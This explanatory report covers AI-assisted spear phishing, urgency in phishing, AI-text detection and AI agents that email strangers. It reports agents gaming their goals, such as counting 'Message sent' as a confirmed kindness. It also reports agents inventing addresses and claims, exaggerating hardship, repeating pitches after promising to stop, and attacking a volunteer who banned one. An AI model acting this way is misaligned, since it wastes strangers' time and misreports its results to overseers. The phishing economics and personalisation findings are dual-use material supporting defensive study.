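A low click rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker may need only one employee's account to get into an organisation, and a 10% click rate across a large staff gives them many chances. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Barracuda Networks, a security vendor, that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was involved in 66% of data breaches. Click rates also don't measure business email compromise that doesn't use a link.

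### What personal detail costs

In Braunschweig, preparing personalised emails for 4,010 people cost about $120, or 3 cents each. The researchers spent $20 on web searches and estimated $100 for renting a graphics processor for 50 hours. Heiding and colleagues paid about 4 cents per email for research and writing with commercial models. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues put the cost of generating an email at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. None of these figures includes the cost of building the software.

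People cost far more than software. The researcher in Braunschweig took seven minutes per email, which would cost about $4 at the average American wage Heiding and colleagues use, $34.55 an hour. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes, or about $19, to collect as much information as their software did and write an email from it.

They also estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model calculates the expected income from an email as

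income = chance of a click × chance that a click pays × $136

where $136 is an industry estimate of the proceeds from a successful attack. With a 54% click rate and the median marketing figure of 2.35%, an email brings in about $1.70, whether an expert or a language model wrote it. The difference lies almost entirely in the time. The model allows one minute for an automated email and 30 for an expert's, so a sender in a low-wage country makes $98 an hour with automation and $1.20 without it.

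The multiple depends heavily on the assumptions. It is about 80 in that example, but 36 if 7.9% of clicks make money, and at American wages the expert loses money, so no multiple exists. With the click rate from Braunschweig, the $98 an hour falls to about $15. The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so the researchers say their profit estimates are probably too high.

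A more serious problem is that the experts' 54% click rate came from a single email to the whole group, while the model includes 30 minutes of work for every recipient. Half an hour divided among 25 people is little more than a minute each, which removes most of automation's advantage. Heiding and colleagues reply, in effect, that one email would not suit a larger and more varied audience. That is plausible, but they didn't test the click rate of a single email sent to such an audience. The safer conclusion is that automation makes it practical to research individual targets who were previously not worth the time.

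Criminals don't necessarily make good use of this. Proofpoint makes one of the commercial filters that Afane and colleagues tested, and its December post *2026* (2026) describes attackers' actual use of AI in email as "much sloppier" than the warnings suggest. The experiments show what a competent team can do with the tools rather than what most inboxes receive.

### Detecting tailored messages

Heiding and colleagues also tested language models as detectors. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked it to rate how suspicious each one was from 0 to 100. With a score of 50 or more counted as phishing, the model caught 353 of 363 phishing emails (97.25%) and flagged no legitimate ones. It caught every tailored email, and the ten it missed were among 53 ordinary phishing emails from public collections and one researcher's inbox.

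The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail would be useless in practice, but it would still raise no false alarms in a test this small about one time in twenty. The phishing emails were also less varied than their number suggests, since the researchers' own software generated 301 of them from the same basic instructions.

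The result also depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o caught only 15% of the machine-written emails from the experiment with volunteers, and it flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones. Both models date from 2024, so the gap between them matters less now, but it shows that two leading models of the same period could differ greatly on the same emails.

When the researchers asked Claude to explain its suspicions, it often pointed to the sender's address and to what the email said about the sender. The volunteers most often gave the same reason. Personal details can make the text fit the recipient, but in these tests the sender was still a stranger with an unfamiliar domain. None of these studies tested a tailored email from a colleague's stolen account, which would remove that clue.

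## Urgency in filters and in readers' decisions

A recipient who looks closely at a tailored email may notice that the sender is a stranger. Many phishing messages discourage a close look by setting a deadline. A deadline can also affect the text filter's score and where a priority inbox places the message.

### Why a filter can't block urgency

A text filter can learn that "act now" and "immediately" are common in phishing, as it can for any other phrase. *Phishing Codebook* (2024), a guide for researchers who label phishing emails, counts a message as urgent if it mentions a time limit, uses a word such as "immediately" or "soon", or implies time pressure. People can apply that definition with some judgement, but a program that searched for "soon" would also flag "see you soon".

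Wanted mail is often urgent too. Password-reset links expire, banks ask customers to confirm a payment within minutes, invoices fall due, and relatives write from hospitals. As an invented example, suppose urgent phrases appear in 40% of phishing and 5% of wanted mail, and 10 messages in 1,000 are phishing. Blocking every urgent message would stop 4 phishing emails and about 50 wanted ones. Urgency is strong evidence here, with a likelihood ratio of 8, but it raises the probability of phishing only from 1% to about 7.5%. The filter needs other evidence before it blocks a message, and the wanted messages it would lose are among those for which delay does the most harm.

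A sender can also convey a deadline without any stock phrase. Compare two messages about a day trip:

- "Urgent: reply immediately or lose your seat."
- "I'm giving the driver the names at six, and there's one seat left."

Both tell the reader to answer soon, but the second contains only words that are common in ordinary mail. A classifier that analyses the meaning of the sentence could still detect the deadline. The deadline would not show that the message was fraudulent, since a real organiser would write the same thing. Whether machine-written spam is more urgent on average than human-written spam is a separate question, and answering it depends on detecting who wrote each message.

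### Less time, more mistakes

The usual explanation for urgency's effect is that people concentrate on the deadline and neglect the source, grammar and spelling. *Theoretical basis and occurrence of internet fraud victimisation*, a review of the psychology, describes several studies that support this and one that found urgency had no effect on how people process phishing emails.

Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), in *Email fraud*, tested the effect of time pressure by asking 224 students and staff at a British university to judge 18 phishing emails and 18 genuine ones. Half the participants, chosen at random, had five minutes for the whole task. The others worked at their own pace and took about 10 to 15 minutes.

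The researchers measured accuracy with d′, a score that rises when people identify more phishing and falls when they mistake genuine mail for phishing. Guessing would give a score of 0. The hurried group averaged 1.00 and the other group 1.19. For a reader with no bias towards either answer, that is the difference between about 69% and 72% correct, or roughly one more mistake in 36 emails. The time limit had a real but small effect, explaining about 3% of the variation between participants.

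Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, found that the effect of time pressure on susceptibility depends on the type of fraud. They showed 170 people in China 16 online scenarios, half of them fraudulent. Some promised a gain and others threatened a loss. Half the participants had a time limit for each question, set slightly above the average time the others had taken.

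The time limit made people worse at recognising frauds that threatened a loss, but did not significantly affect how well they recognised frauds that promised a gain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an unexpected gain is a strong enough warning sign for people to notice in a hurry. A false security notice gives no such obvious sign, so people need time to check it. The evidence for this difference between the two kinds of fraud is only moderately strong (p = 0.026), and each participant saw just four examples of each kind.

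In both experiments, the researchers imposed the time limit, whereas the sender of an email can only claim that one exists. A recipient who doubts the claim can take as long as they like.

### Urgent emails in real inboxes

Field studies come closer to this situation, and their results conflict. Williams, Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace*, analysed simulated phishing at a large British public body. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, analysed simulations at 20 companies owned by one European group. *Social engineering and organisational dependencies in phishing* reports a simulation at a multinational financial firm, and *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises two experiments with students. Some of these studies examined scarcity, the claim that time or supply is limited, rather than urgency itself.

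| Participants | What differed between emails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 62,000 British public employees | Nine emails, rated for urgency and authority | Both raised clicks, authority more than urgency |
| More than 1,300 company employees | 31 templates, labelled for urgency, authority and other features | No relation between urgency or authority and unsafe actions |
| 56,000 staff of a financial firm | Five emails using social proof, authority and scarcity | Social proof worked best, followed by authority and scarcity |
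| 2,624 students | Six persuasion techniques | Scarcity was one of four that raised responses; authority lowered them |
| 7,225 students | Eight versions of an email | 37.3% clicked on a threat to their course registration, against 13.3% overall |

The null result for urgency in the second row deserves weight because Tóth and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a correlation as small as 0.03. They sent more than 13,000 emails during 2024, and 5.1% led to an unsafe action such as a click or a download. Unsafe actions had a correlation of 0.07 with appeals to helpfulness and 0.06 with senders who appeared to be internal, but no meaningful relationship with urgency (p > 0.7). The researchers suggest that employees have grown used to urgent phishing. These employees received regular phishing simulations, and anyone who fell for one had to complete training, so the result may not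 apply to people without such practice.

But the templates differed in much more than urgency. Among the urgent ones, a request for "quick approval" succeeded 10.6% of the time, a notice about a changed VPN service 3.6% and a warning about an unusual sign-in 2.9%. The study shows that urgent emails as a group did no better than others, but it can't show what would happen if someone added a deadline to the approval request and changed nothing else. The British study has the same problem because it used only nine emails, and having more recipients doesn't fix that. A threat to course registration concerns something almost every student cares about, so relevance may explain its success as well as pressure does.

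Even summaries of the same experiment differ. According to *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024), De Bona and Paci found that employees were more vulnerable to phishing that used urgency. Tóth and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that urgency and authority have become less effective. Both summaries could be right if urgency worked better than authority but neither worked very well.

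People's own explanations are just as divided. When Francia and colleagues asked working adults what made simulated phishing convincing or suspicious, they cited urgency as convincing 43 times and as suspicious 39 times. One participant said a 48-hour deadline "got me thinking", while another wondered why there was any pressure. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 8 of 25 participants mentioned urgent wording. Two said it made them more likely to click, because they would want to fix the problem at once, and six said it made them less likely to.

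Pressure may matter more after a reader clicks than before. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that payments were concentrated in encounters where the scammer had applied time pressure. This was an observational study of job scams, not an email experiment, and people who lost money may remember the pressure better than those who didn't. Still, clicking takes a second and needs little persuasion, while a person about to transfer money has a reason to stop and think. A study that counts only clicks would miss any effect of pressure on the decision to pay.

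### Rating how hard a message is to recognise

Click rates are difficult to compare because some phishing emails are much harder to recognise than others. In exercises at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), click rates ranged from 3.2% to 49.3%, according to its slides. Greene, Theofanos and Kostick (2018) studied exercises with about 70 staff at a US government research institution and found that people who clicked could interpret the same cue differently from people who didn't, depending on their work.

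NIST developed the Phish Scale to account for this. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how a trainer uses it to rate an email in three steps.

1. The trainer counts the cues that might give the email away. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, lookalike domains, generic greetings and a sense of urgency. Every instance counts, so five language errors are five cues.
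2. The trainer rates how well the email's story fits the recipients, which the guide calls premise alignment. Four elements each score from 0 to 8: whether the story imitates a workplace process, is relevant to the recipients' work, fits current events, and makes them worry about the consequences of not clicking. The trainer then subtracts up to 8 points for relevant training or warnings. A total of 10 or less is weak, 11 to 17 is medium, and 18 or more is strong.
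3. The trainer looks up the combination in a table.

| Cues | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| 9 to 14 | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| 15 or more | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose the false invoice from harbour-paper.example demands payment today. It has three cues: the lookalike domain, the imitation of a business process and the time pressure. A trainer might give it 8 points for process, 8 for relevance, 2 for current events and 4 for consequences, then subtract 2 for training. The total of 20 is strong, so with only three cues the invoice is "very difficult" to recognise. Twelve spelling mistakes would raise the count to 15 cues and make it only "moderately difficult". If a language model corrected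 the mistakes, the invoice would be "very difficult" again.

Urgency counts in the calculation both as a cue, which makes the email easier to recognise as phishing, and as a worry about consequences, which makes the story more compelling and the email harder to recognise. Removing the deadline from the invoice would take away one cue and perhaps all 4 points for consequences. The alignment would fall to medium, but the invoice would still be rated "very difficult".

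The scale is rough, since it counts a typing error as much as a forged domain and depends on how well the trainer knows the recipients' work. But it helps explain the conflicting field results, because the same deadline can fit one employee's routine and seem absurd to another.

### Priority inboxes and summaries

Some mail apps rank messages that have passed the filter. Apple says that Priority Messages in its Mail app shows "your most urgent emails", such as a boarding pass or a same-day dinner invitation. A false deadline could plausibly help move a phishing email that has passed the filter to the top of the inbox, where the priority label might also make it look trustworthy.

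Several reports describe phishing in these lists. Android Authority's *Apple Intelligence is falling for phishing emails* (2024) described a test version that marked phishing as a priority and seemed to judge messages by their text, not the sender's address. In *Apple “Intelligence” is promoting phishing attempts in Priority in Apple Mail*, a post on Apple's user forum, a customer complained that three of the four messages in the priority list were phishing. heise online's *New AI sorting* reports that a journalist found an email about a false refund of 376 francs at the top of the "Important" category, which a separate sorting system produces. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, had also prioritised the email.

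The AI Incident Database groups five news reports about the problem. According to one of their headlines, Apple's AI rewords scam messages so that they look more legitimate. A summary could do this by accident if it left out the clumsy phrasing or odd address that would have warned the reader.

This is very little evidence. The reports show that early versions of these features sometimes promoted phishing, but not how often or whether urgency was the reason. The refund message, for instance, offered money, which may have been the reason instead. A proper test would send the same false notice with and without a deadline to many inboxes and compare how often the software promoted each version. No such test appears to have been published.

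### Checking through a second channel

Security training often tells people to distrust urgent email. This advice helps people catch crude threats and gives them a reason to slow down, which should help with the false loss warnings that Lyu and colleagues' participants misjudged in a hurry. It doesn't help people recognize phishing that isn't urgent. In Tóth and colleagues' study, a non-urgent request to update personal information succeeded 10.8% of the time, the highest rate among templates sent to at least 20 of the 30 groups of employees.

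The advice also does harm when the message is real, because a reader who rejects all urgent mail loses genuine messages, just as a filter that blocks it does. A customer who deletes a genuine fraud alert gives the thief more time, and a clerk who ignores a genuine final demand may lose a supplier. *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* describes an experiment in which the combination of authority and scarcity was the most likely to arouse suspicion, in genuine emails as well as phishing.

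A safer response is to check the claim through a second channel that the message did not supply. Someone who gets a security alert can open the account from a bookmark. A clerk can phone the supplier on a number from an old contract, and a parent can call the child who supposedly needs money. The Eclectic Light Company's *What to do if Apple contacts you about malware or security* (2024) says any message about security is "almost certainly" phishing, which is too sweeping, but it also recommends looking at the account on iCloud.com. If the account doesn't match the message, the message is a scam or a mistake.

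Checking a request on the bank's website or by phoning the supplier works because the fraudster who wrote the email usually doesn't control the website or the supplier's telephone. The recipient doesn't have to judge the writing, so it doesn't matter how well a language model wrote it. Judging by appearance is unreliable even for older phishing. Participants in a study by Jones and colleagues tended to accept three well-branded phishing emails in the names of FedEx, Amazon and PayPal, and to reject two genuine emails with poor formatting.

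Francia and colleagues recorded 62 comments about whether email was the right channel for a request, and in 58 of them participants cited the channel as a reason for suspicion. One participant would have looked for the document in Microsoft Teams, and another would have expected a phone call. When participants chose something other than opening the link, they chose to investigate further about half the time. These were survey answers, however, and none of the experiments described here measured how many frauds such checks prevent.

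Checking a request fails if the recipient uses contact details from the message. Replying to the email also fails if a fraudster has taken over the supplier's mailbox, because the fraudster will answer. Calling a number the recipient already knows would still expose that fraud. An incoming call is weaker evidence, and Lyu and colleagues warn that face-swapping software can make even a video call misleading.

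Second-channel checks also take time, so a firm can't make one for every email. It can require them for new bank details, unusual payments and requests for passwords, whether or not the message is urgent. They are least useful with strangers, because the recipient doesn't already have a phone number to call. When an AI agent writes that it has 24 hours to earn a few dollars, there may be nobody else who can confirm the claim.

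## AI agents that write to strangers

An AI agent may email strangers because a person told it to find hundreds of people and write to each of them. Or a person may give the agent a broad goal, such as earning money, and the agent may choose email as a way to pursue that goal. The agent that told Schneier it had 24 hours to earn a few dollars seems to be an example of the second case. Someone who ordered a mailing can call it off, but someone who set a broad goal may not know that the agent has sent any email.

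### Flattery by the hundred

In *Laying it on thick*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) describes a sharp increase in promotional email. He attributes it to users asking AI agents to find, say, 500 people to promote a project to, write each of them a custom email and send it from the user's account. He infers this from the emails and hasn't seen the instructions. The emails promote web apps, publications or hobbies, and they connect the project to the recipient's own work, often to an obscure part of it.

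Sloan does not object to cold email that is sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal. He objects to these tailored emails because they pretend to come from someone who knows the recipient's work. He considers them worse than mass advertisements, which make no such claim.

Paul Kafasis makes a similar complaint on his humour blog. In One Foot Tsunami's *Previous “In My Inbox” posts*, he says that until very recently nearly everything that reached his inbox was valid, thanks to paid spam filtering. By November 2026 he was getting dozens of nonsense pitches a day. Earlier, about 90 minutes after he published a post about a woman who had become a doctor at 72, someone used her story to try to sell his company payroll software. A week after he posted a complaint about AI-written email, a student invited him to join her website and said she loved the post, though he is fairly sure she hadn't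 read it.

Both men judge by the emails' style and can't prove that a language model wrote any particular one. They also publish regularly online, so they probably get more of this mail than most people. But their experience fits the filter tests, in which new messages without stock phrases or known bad links often got through.

These pitches are also tedious to refuse. Heer (2026), in *Robots Are Ruining My Inbox, Too*, points out that they have no unsubscribe link because he isn't on a mailing list, so he has to answer each sender himself. One sender had written to him three times since early October, each time about a different app. Google and Yahoo's one-click unsubscribe rule doesn't help because it covers only bulk senders.

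### What a long email used to prove

Kafasis used to think a fairly long, well-written email was probably worth a look, because somebody had made an effort to write it. The reasoning behind that habit is sound, and a little arithmetic shows why it no longer works. A sender who wants to make money will write to someone only if

chance of success × gain from success > cost of the email

In the Braunschweig phishing study, a tailored email cost about $4 of a person's time but only 3 cents with language models. If a successful pitch earns the sender $100, a $4 email is worth sending only to people with more than a 4% chance of accepting, while a 3-cent email is worth sending to anyone with more than a 3 in 10,000 chance.

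Jay, in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, says that the effort of writing a pitch never guaranteed that it was good but did limit how many a sender could write. The recipient could therefore assume that the sender saw a reasonable chance of interest. The same words are much weaker evidence of that now that an AI agent can write them.

Readers can no longer use the effort behind an email as a rough test for pitches that weren't worth anyone's time. That test never gave much protection against fraud, because a fraudster who hoped to steal $100,000 could easily justify an hour's research on the victim.

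The loss also hurts people who still write their own emails. Someone who spent an hour on a letter to an author has no obvious way to show it, and Sloan says the imitations make it harder for sincere people to write to others about their projects. Jay wonders whether a typo might become valuable as a sign that a person typed the message, but that probably wouldn't last long, since a language model can make typos too.

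### The AI Village's thank-you notes

The AI Village is a project, run by the non-profit Sage, in which language models work together on goals set by the project's staff. Each agent has a computer, a Google Workspace account and access to a group chat. On 22 December 2025 the staff asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could that week. The request didn't mention email, but an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

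AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) describes AI agents' attempts at acts of kindness, in a summary written by a language model and labeled as possibly containing errors. On the first day, Claude Haiku sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus sent 11. By Christmas Day, the agents had counted 157 acts of kindness. They had received one confirmed positive response, from someone with a chair-caning business.

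The agents had replaced a difficult measure of success with an easy one. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) used the project's public logs to work out how Opus came to write to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. Opus found Pike's address in the public record of a code change and wrote him six paragraphs of thanks. It recorded the act as complete after checking that Gmail displayed "Message sent" and that the count in the Sent folder had risen from 58 to 59. These checks showed that the email had gone out, but the staff had asked for proof that the recipient liked it. Pike was furious and said so in public.

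The goal encouraged this because it was to perform as many acts as possible, and an agent can write thank-you notes all day with little effort. According to Opus's log, it wrote to three well-known programmers in about half an hour.

Two other programmers complained directly. Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, replied "Stop." On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first, and changed their standing instructions to match. The agents stopped the campaign and spent the rest of the day writing a guide to kindness by consent and building a form people could use to ask for help.

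Willison at first thought an instruction was a weak remedy, because the staff could have taken the email accounts away. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for another account, so it would need the instruction anyway.

The staff had also had a warning. In November they reported that four of the agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said after the Pike incident that the team should probably have changed the instructions in November. Willison thinks it was a mistake, regardless of the errors, to let software email strangers without human review, because a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time.

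An agent can start writing to strangers without a goal that rewards volume. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* describes an agent that Alexander Yue, a Stanford student, built in 306 lines of code. He gave it memory, web access and a limited credit balance, and told it to decide what to do. It turned to philosophy papers, and in late February 2026 it wrote to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin about one of his. It also wrote to a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. Shevlin replied, but the agent couldn't read his answer. After he posted about the exchange, more agents that had seen the post emailed him questions.

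### iLands

iLands gives its agents a financial reason to write. It is a platform where people create agents with a lasting identity, a memory and a balance of tokens, which pay for the computing the agents use. A post by the journalist Ernie Smith, Smith (2026), reproduces a statement in which the founder, Kaixin Tang, explains the system. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends about 230 a day, so the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. One job at $20 would pay for another 87.

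In September 2026, iLands agents wrote to journalists, lawyers and academics to offer paid work. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists some of the offers, including checking an article for $20, describing footage from exposed surveillance cameras and explaining what an AI agent is. Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, counted roughly 40 emails in a week. Nearly all began with a reference to his research, and most asked for money in some way.

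Some agents begged for help. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes one called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child and which described finding work as "a survival mechanic". Tang's statement suggests that such pleas were exaggerated, because an agent that runs out of tokens enters a reversible state called "Deep Rest", and only 173 of more than 27,000 agents (0.6%) were in it. But iLands was covering much of the cost at the time, so the share could rise if iLands stopped.

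The reports of how many emails agents send come from individual inboxes. Smith's longer article, Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), describes over a dozen pitches in three days, all from the domain iLands.app and most for around $25. An AI agent on iLands, favour_ilands (2026), later disputed the numbers in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, noting that Smith's article also mentions "half a dozen" emails in two days and a group that arrived within three hours. These figures are compatible, because Smith had posted the half-dozen count one day earlier and the three hours apply only to the emails in his screenshots. If anything, the counts suggest that the emails were arriving faster.

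Tang apologised to Sebo and said a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind the emails. The company was reviewing itself, but the claim could well be true. An agent that uses up tokens with every action, can search the web and has an email address doesn't need an order to start selling. If there are tens of thousands of such agents, many will probably try it. Individual users may still have told their agents to advertise. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, thinks this is likely for Valdris, an agent that was trying to sell a Dungeons & Dragons adventure.

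According to its public log, Valdris wrote on 11 September to Rascal, the games publication where Codega works. The next day it read that another site, EN World, did not accept AI-generated work, and it didn't write to that site. Yun also reported skipping a publication with such a policy. A published refusal therefore deters some agents, provided they find it. Rascal has a policy against AI too, but Valdris recorded the refusal only after a staff member had answered its email. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту*, published on a Russian security news site, that some other agents promised not to write again if they got no reply, and then repeated the offer.

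After the complaints, iLands added a link that lets recipients unsubscribe from all its agents at once. Tang said the company was still reviewing sending limits and ways to stop several agents from writing to the same person. The platform kept growing. Antipov reported more than 70,000 active agents on 16 September, and iLands counted 77,508 on 23 October. A month later, Kafasis and Heer complained about AI-written pitches, though neither linked them to iLands.

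### What the senders got back

A reply rate would show how often recipients welcome such mail. The available results are mostly those of single agents:

| Sender | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village | 157 "acts of kindness" by Christmas Day 2025, largely emails | One confirmed positive response and several complaints |
| Yue's agent | Three emails to researchers | One reply |
| Kudzu, an agent told to earn money | Tried to sell its work in six markets, then wrote to journalists | Earned $0 after its owner had spent $147.17 on computing |
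| Yun, on iLands | Two weeks of pitches and a paid listing | No orders through the listing in 26 days |
| Pip, on iLands | An email to Shevlin asking for work | A reply and a paid commission |

*There's a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) takes its figures for Kudzu from the agent's own email and a blog post it linked to. Kudzu, like Yun, was trying to attract attention by describing its failure, so both had a reason to make their results sound bad. iLands, which features Pip on its home page as a success, has the opposite incentive. These cases don't give a reply rate for AI sales email in general, partly because companies that send such mail for clients choose their recipients more carefully than an agent that writes to famous programmers on Christmas Day.

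### Ten emails a day from people who each send five

Sending limits don't protect a popular recipient if there are enough senders. As an invented example, suppose 20,000 people each let an agent send five emails a day from their own mailboxes. The agents all choose from the same 10,000 journalists, academics and company founders, whose work and addresses are easy to find. The number of emails each recipient gets per day is

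senders × emails per sender ÷ recipients = 20,000 × 5 ÷ 10,000 = 10

That is 70 a week, compared with the about 40 that Sebo counted. Suppose also that all the recipients use personal Gmail accounts and report one email in 200 as spam. The table compares these senders with a single company that sends the same 100,000 emails.

| | One company | 20,000 people with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Emails per sender per day | 100,000 | 5 |
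| Compared with Google's threshold for bulk senders | 20 times as many | One thousandth |
| Spam reports per sender | 500 a day | One every 40 days |
| Emails per recipient per day | 10 | 10 |

The complaint rate is 0.5% in both columns, above Google's limit of 0.3%. The company's rate is based on 500 reports in a day, while the rate for a person with an agent is based on a single report in 40 days, which could be accidental. Blocking the sender doesn't help the recipient much either, because an agent that wrote to everyone on the list in turn would take 2,000 days to get back to the same person.

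Mail from iLands is easier to control than mail from Sloan's promoters because it all comes from one domain. Google counts all mail from a domain together, so agents that each send a little can together count as a bulk sender, and a recipient can block or unsubscribe from all of them. Sloan's promoters use their own accounts, so their mail has no such feature in common.

Services that provide email for agents can limit how many emails each account sends. Nylas, for instance, lets customers set a daily maximum. That would restrain an agent like the one that sent six emails within a minute to the writer of the blog AI Weirdness. But a limit of five emails a day per account would not affect any of the 20,000 senders in the example, and the total amount of mail would still double if the number of senders did.

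The example assumes that agents pick the same people, and the AI Village offers a little evidence that they do. The agents there could coordinate in a group chat, which agents belonging to different people don't have, and the staff had told them to avoid clustering on the same idea. Even so, on Christmas Day Opus was considering Brendan Eich and Linus Torvalds for its next thank-you note, both of whom Haiku had written to the day before.

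### Whether it is spam

Spamhaus defines spam as email that is both unsolicited and bulk. Adding an AI label to a message or making it relevant, for example with a perceptive comment on the recipient's product, changes neither condition. Kgomo treats relevance as a separate question from whether the recipient invited the message and whether the sender accepts a refusal.

Whether the mail is bulk depends on whose messages one counts. One person's promotion of an app to 500 people is bulk mail in the ordinary sense. So are the AI Village's thank-you notes, which came from one project and served one goal. Yue's agent sent three emails, too few to count as bulk.

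iLands is harder to classify. An agent that offers its own service to five editors has probably not sent spam. But the platform provides the domain and the token system that makes agents look for work, and it is the only party that can stop all of them. Those are good reasons to count their mail together, and 40 similar requests to one professor then look like part of a bulk mailing. One can object that different users created the agents and that the agents offered different things. To the professor, this makes little difference.

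In the example with 20,000 mailboxes, each recipient gets 70 unwanted emails a week, even though perhaps none of the senders is a spammer. The harm comes from the total number of emails, which the definition doesn't cover because it describes what one sender does.

### Whether to tolerate it

Jay, whose company makes the database program DB Pro, published two emails from AI agents that make about the best case for tolerating such email. He had mentioned on the forum Hacker News that two users had switched to his product from a rival. One agent, from iLands, named his competitors and offered a research brief for $20 within 48 hours. The other, from a company called Organ, asked why he was offering a discount if customers were already switching. Both emails were short and relevant, and both agents said they were AI.

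Jay says he would rather receive such an email than an automated one disguised as a personal note. He also thinks agents might make useful introductions that would otherwise never happen, and Pip's commission may be an example. Blocking every email that admits to coming from an agent would backfire, because senders would stop admitting it.

Jay disagrees, comparing a disclosed agent email to a recorded sales call, which is unwelcome even if the voice says it is a recording. Sending an email now costs almost nothing, but reading it still takes time. If an email takes 30 seconds to read and dismiss, it uses about 29 cents of the reader's time at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, roughly ten times what it cost to write. A hundred such emails use $29 of the reader's time, so they are worth receiving, on average, only if at least one of them brings a benefit of that size.

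A good introduction could easily be worth more than $29, so the case for tolerating these emails depends on how often they lead to one, and the results so far are not encouraging. Better writing could also raise the cost because, as Kgomo points out, a plausible criticism of one's own work takes longer to dismiss than an irrelevant advertisement. At two minutes each, a hundred emails would use up $115 of the reader's time.

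Agents that write to strangers can cause problems for other people. Jay expects forum users to share less about their work if every detail attracts a sales pitch. AI Weirdness describes an agent that had contributed code to an open-source project and published an angry post about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer there, when he banned it.

Jay proposes several rules for agent email, including disclosure, naming the public source that led to the message, and stopping after one email unless the person replies. His strictest rule is that an agent should contact only people its owner would have contacted personally. This would restore some of the limit that effort used to impose and rule out most of the mail described in this section, since few people would write to 500 strangers by hand. But recipients can't check whether a sender has followed the rule, and a sender who follows it gives up most of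 the advantage of using an agent.

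## Detecting machine-written text and estimating its share of email

Sloan and Kafasis judged from style alone that AI had written the pitches they received. AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. They make too many mistakes to be relied on when deciding what should happen to a single email. Researchers can still use them to estimate how much of a large collection is machine-written, by measuring the detectors' error rates and correcting for them.

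### How detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model gives each possible next word a probability based on the words before it. A detector can therefore run an email through a model and record the probability of each word the writer actually used. The usual summary is called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. If four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the writer had picked each word from four equally likely ones. With probabilities of 1/2, 1/32, 1/4 and 1/16, it is 8. Language models mostly choose likely words, so their text tends to have a lower perplexity than a person's. The security company LevelBlue adds a second measure, burstiness, the variation in sentence structure and length, which also tends to be lower in machine-written text.

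Both measures have a weakness in email because people write highly predictable sentences, such as "Please find the invoice attached", every day without AI help.

Raidar is a detection method that has a language model rewrite a text and counts how many characters change. According to *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), the model tends to leave machine-written text largely unchanged and to revise human-written text much more. If a model changed 60 characters in one 200-character message and 10 in another, the second would be more likely to be machine-written. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) suggests that a model changes its own text least, in which case the number of edits might also reveal which model wrote a message.

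Developers can also train a classifier on labelled examples of human-written and machine-written text. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), a study of Japanese research grants, found that a trained transformer separated them better than a method based only on word frequencies. Such classifiers do best on text like their training examples. T5-Phishing, a detector built for machine-written phishing, did worse than chance on text from three of the six models in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

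### Short, edited and translated messages

All these methods need a fair amount of text, and a fraudulent payment request may be only two lines long. Perplexity, for instance, averages evidence over the words of a message, and the random error in that average shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of words. The error for a 25-word message is therefore about four times as large as for a 400-word one.

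*The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found a related effect using data compression, which shortens a text by exploiting its repeated patterns. Machine-written text compressed further than human-written text of similar length. It also became more compressible as it got longer, while human-written text did not, so the difference is harder to see in short messages.

Editing makes detection harder still. *DetectZoo* (2026) repeated earlier tests in which language models wrote news text from scratch or expanded, polished or rewrote existing text. Detectors did best on text written from scratch and worst on rewritten text. Their average score on ChatGPT's text was 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. But the best detector scored 0.98 on rewritten creative writing, so results vary greatly with the detector and the kind of text. A spammer who asks a model to reword an old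 message is producing rewritten text, which was the hardest type to detect in these tests.

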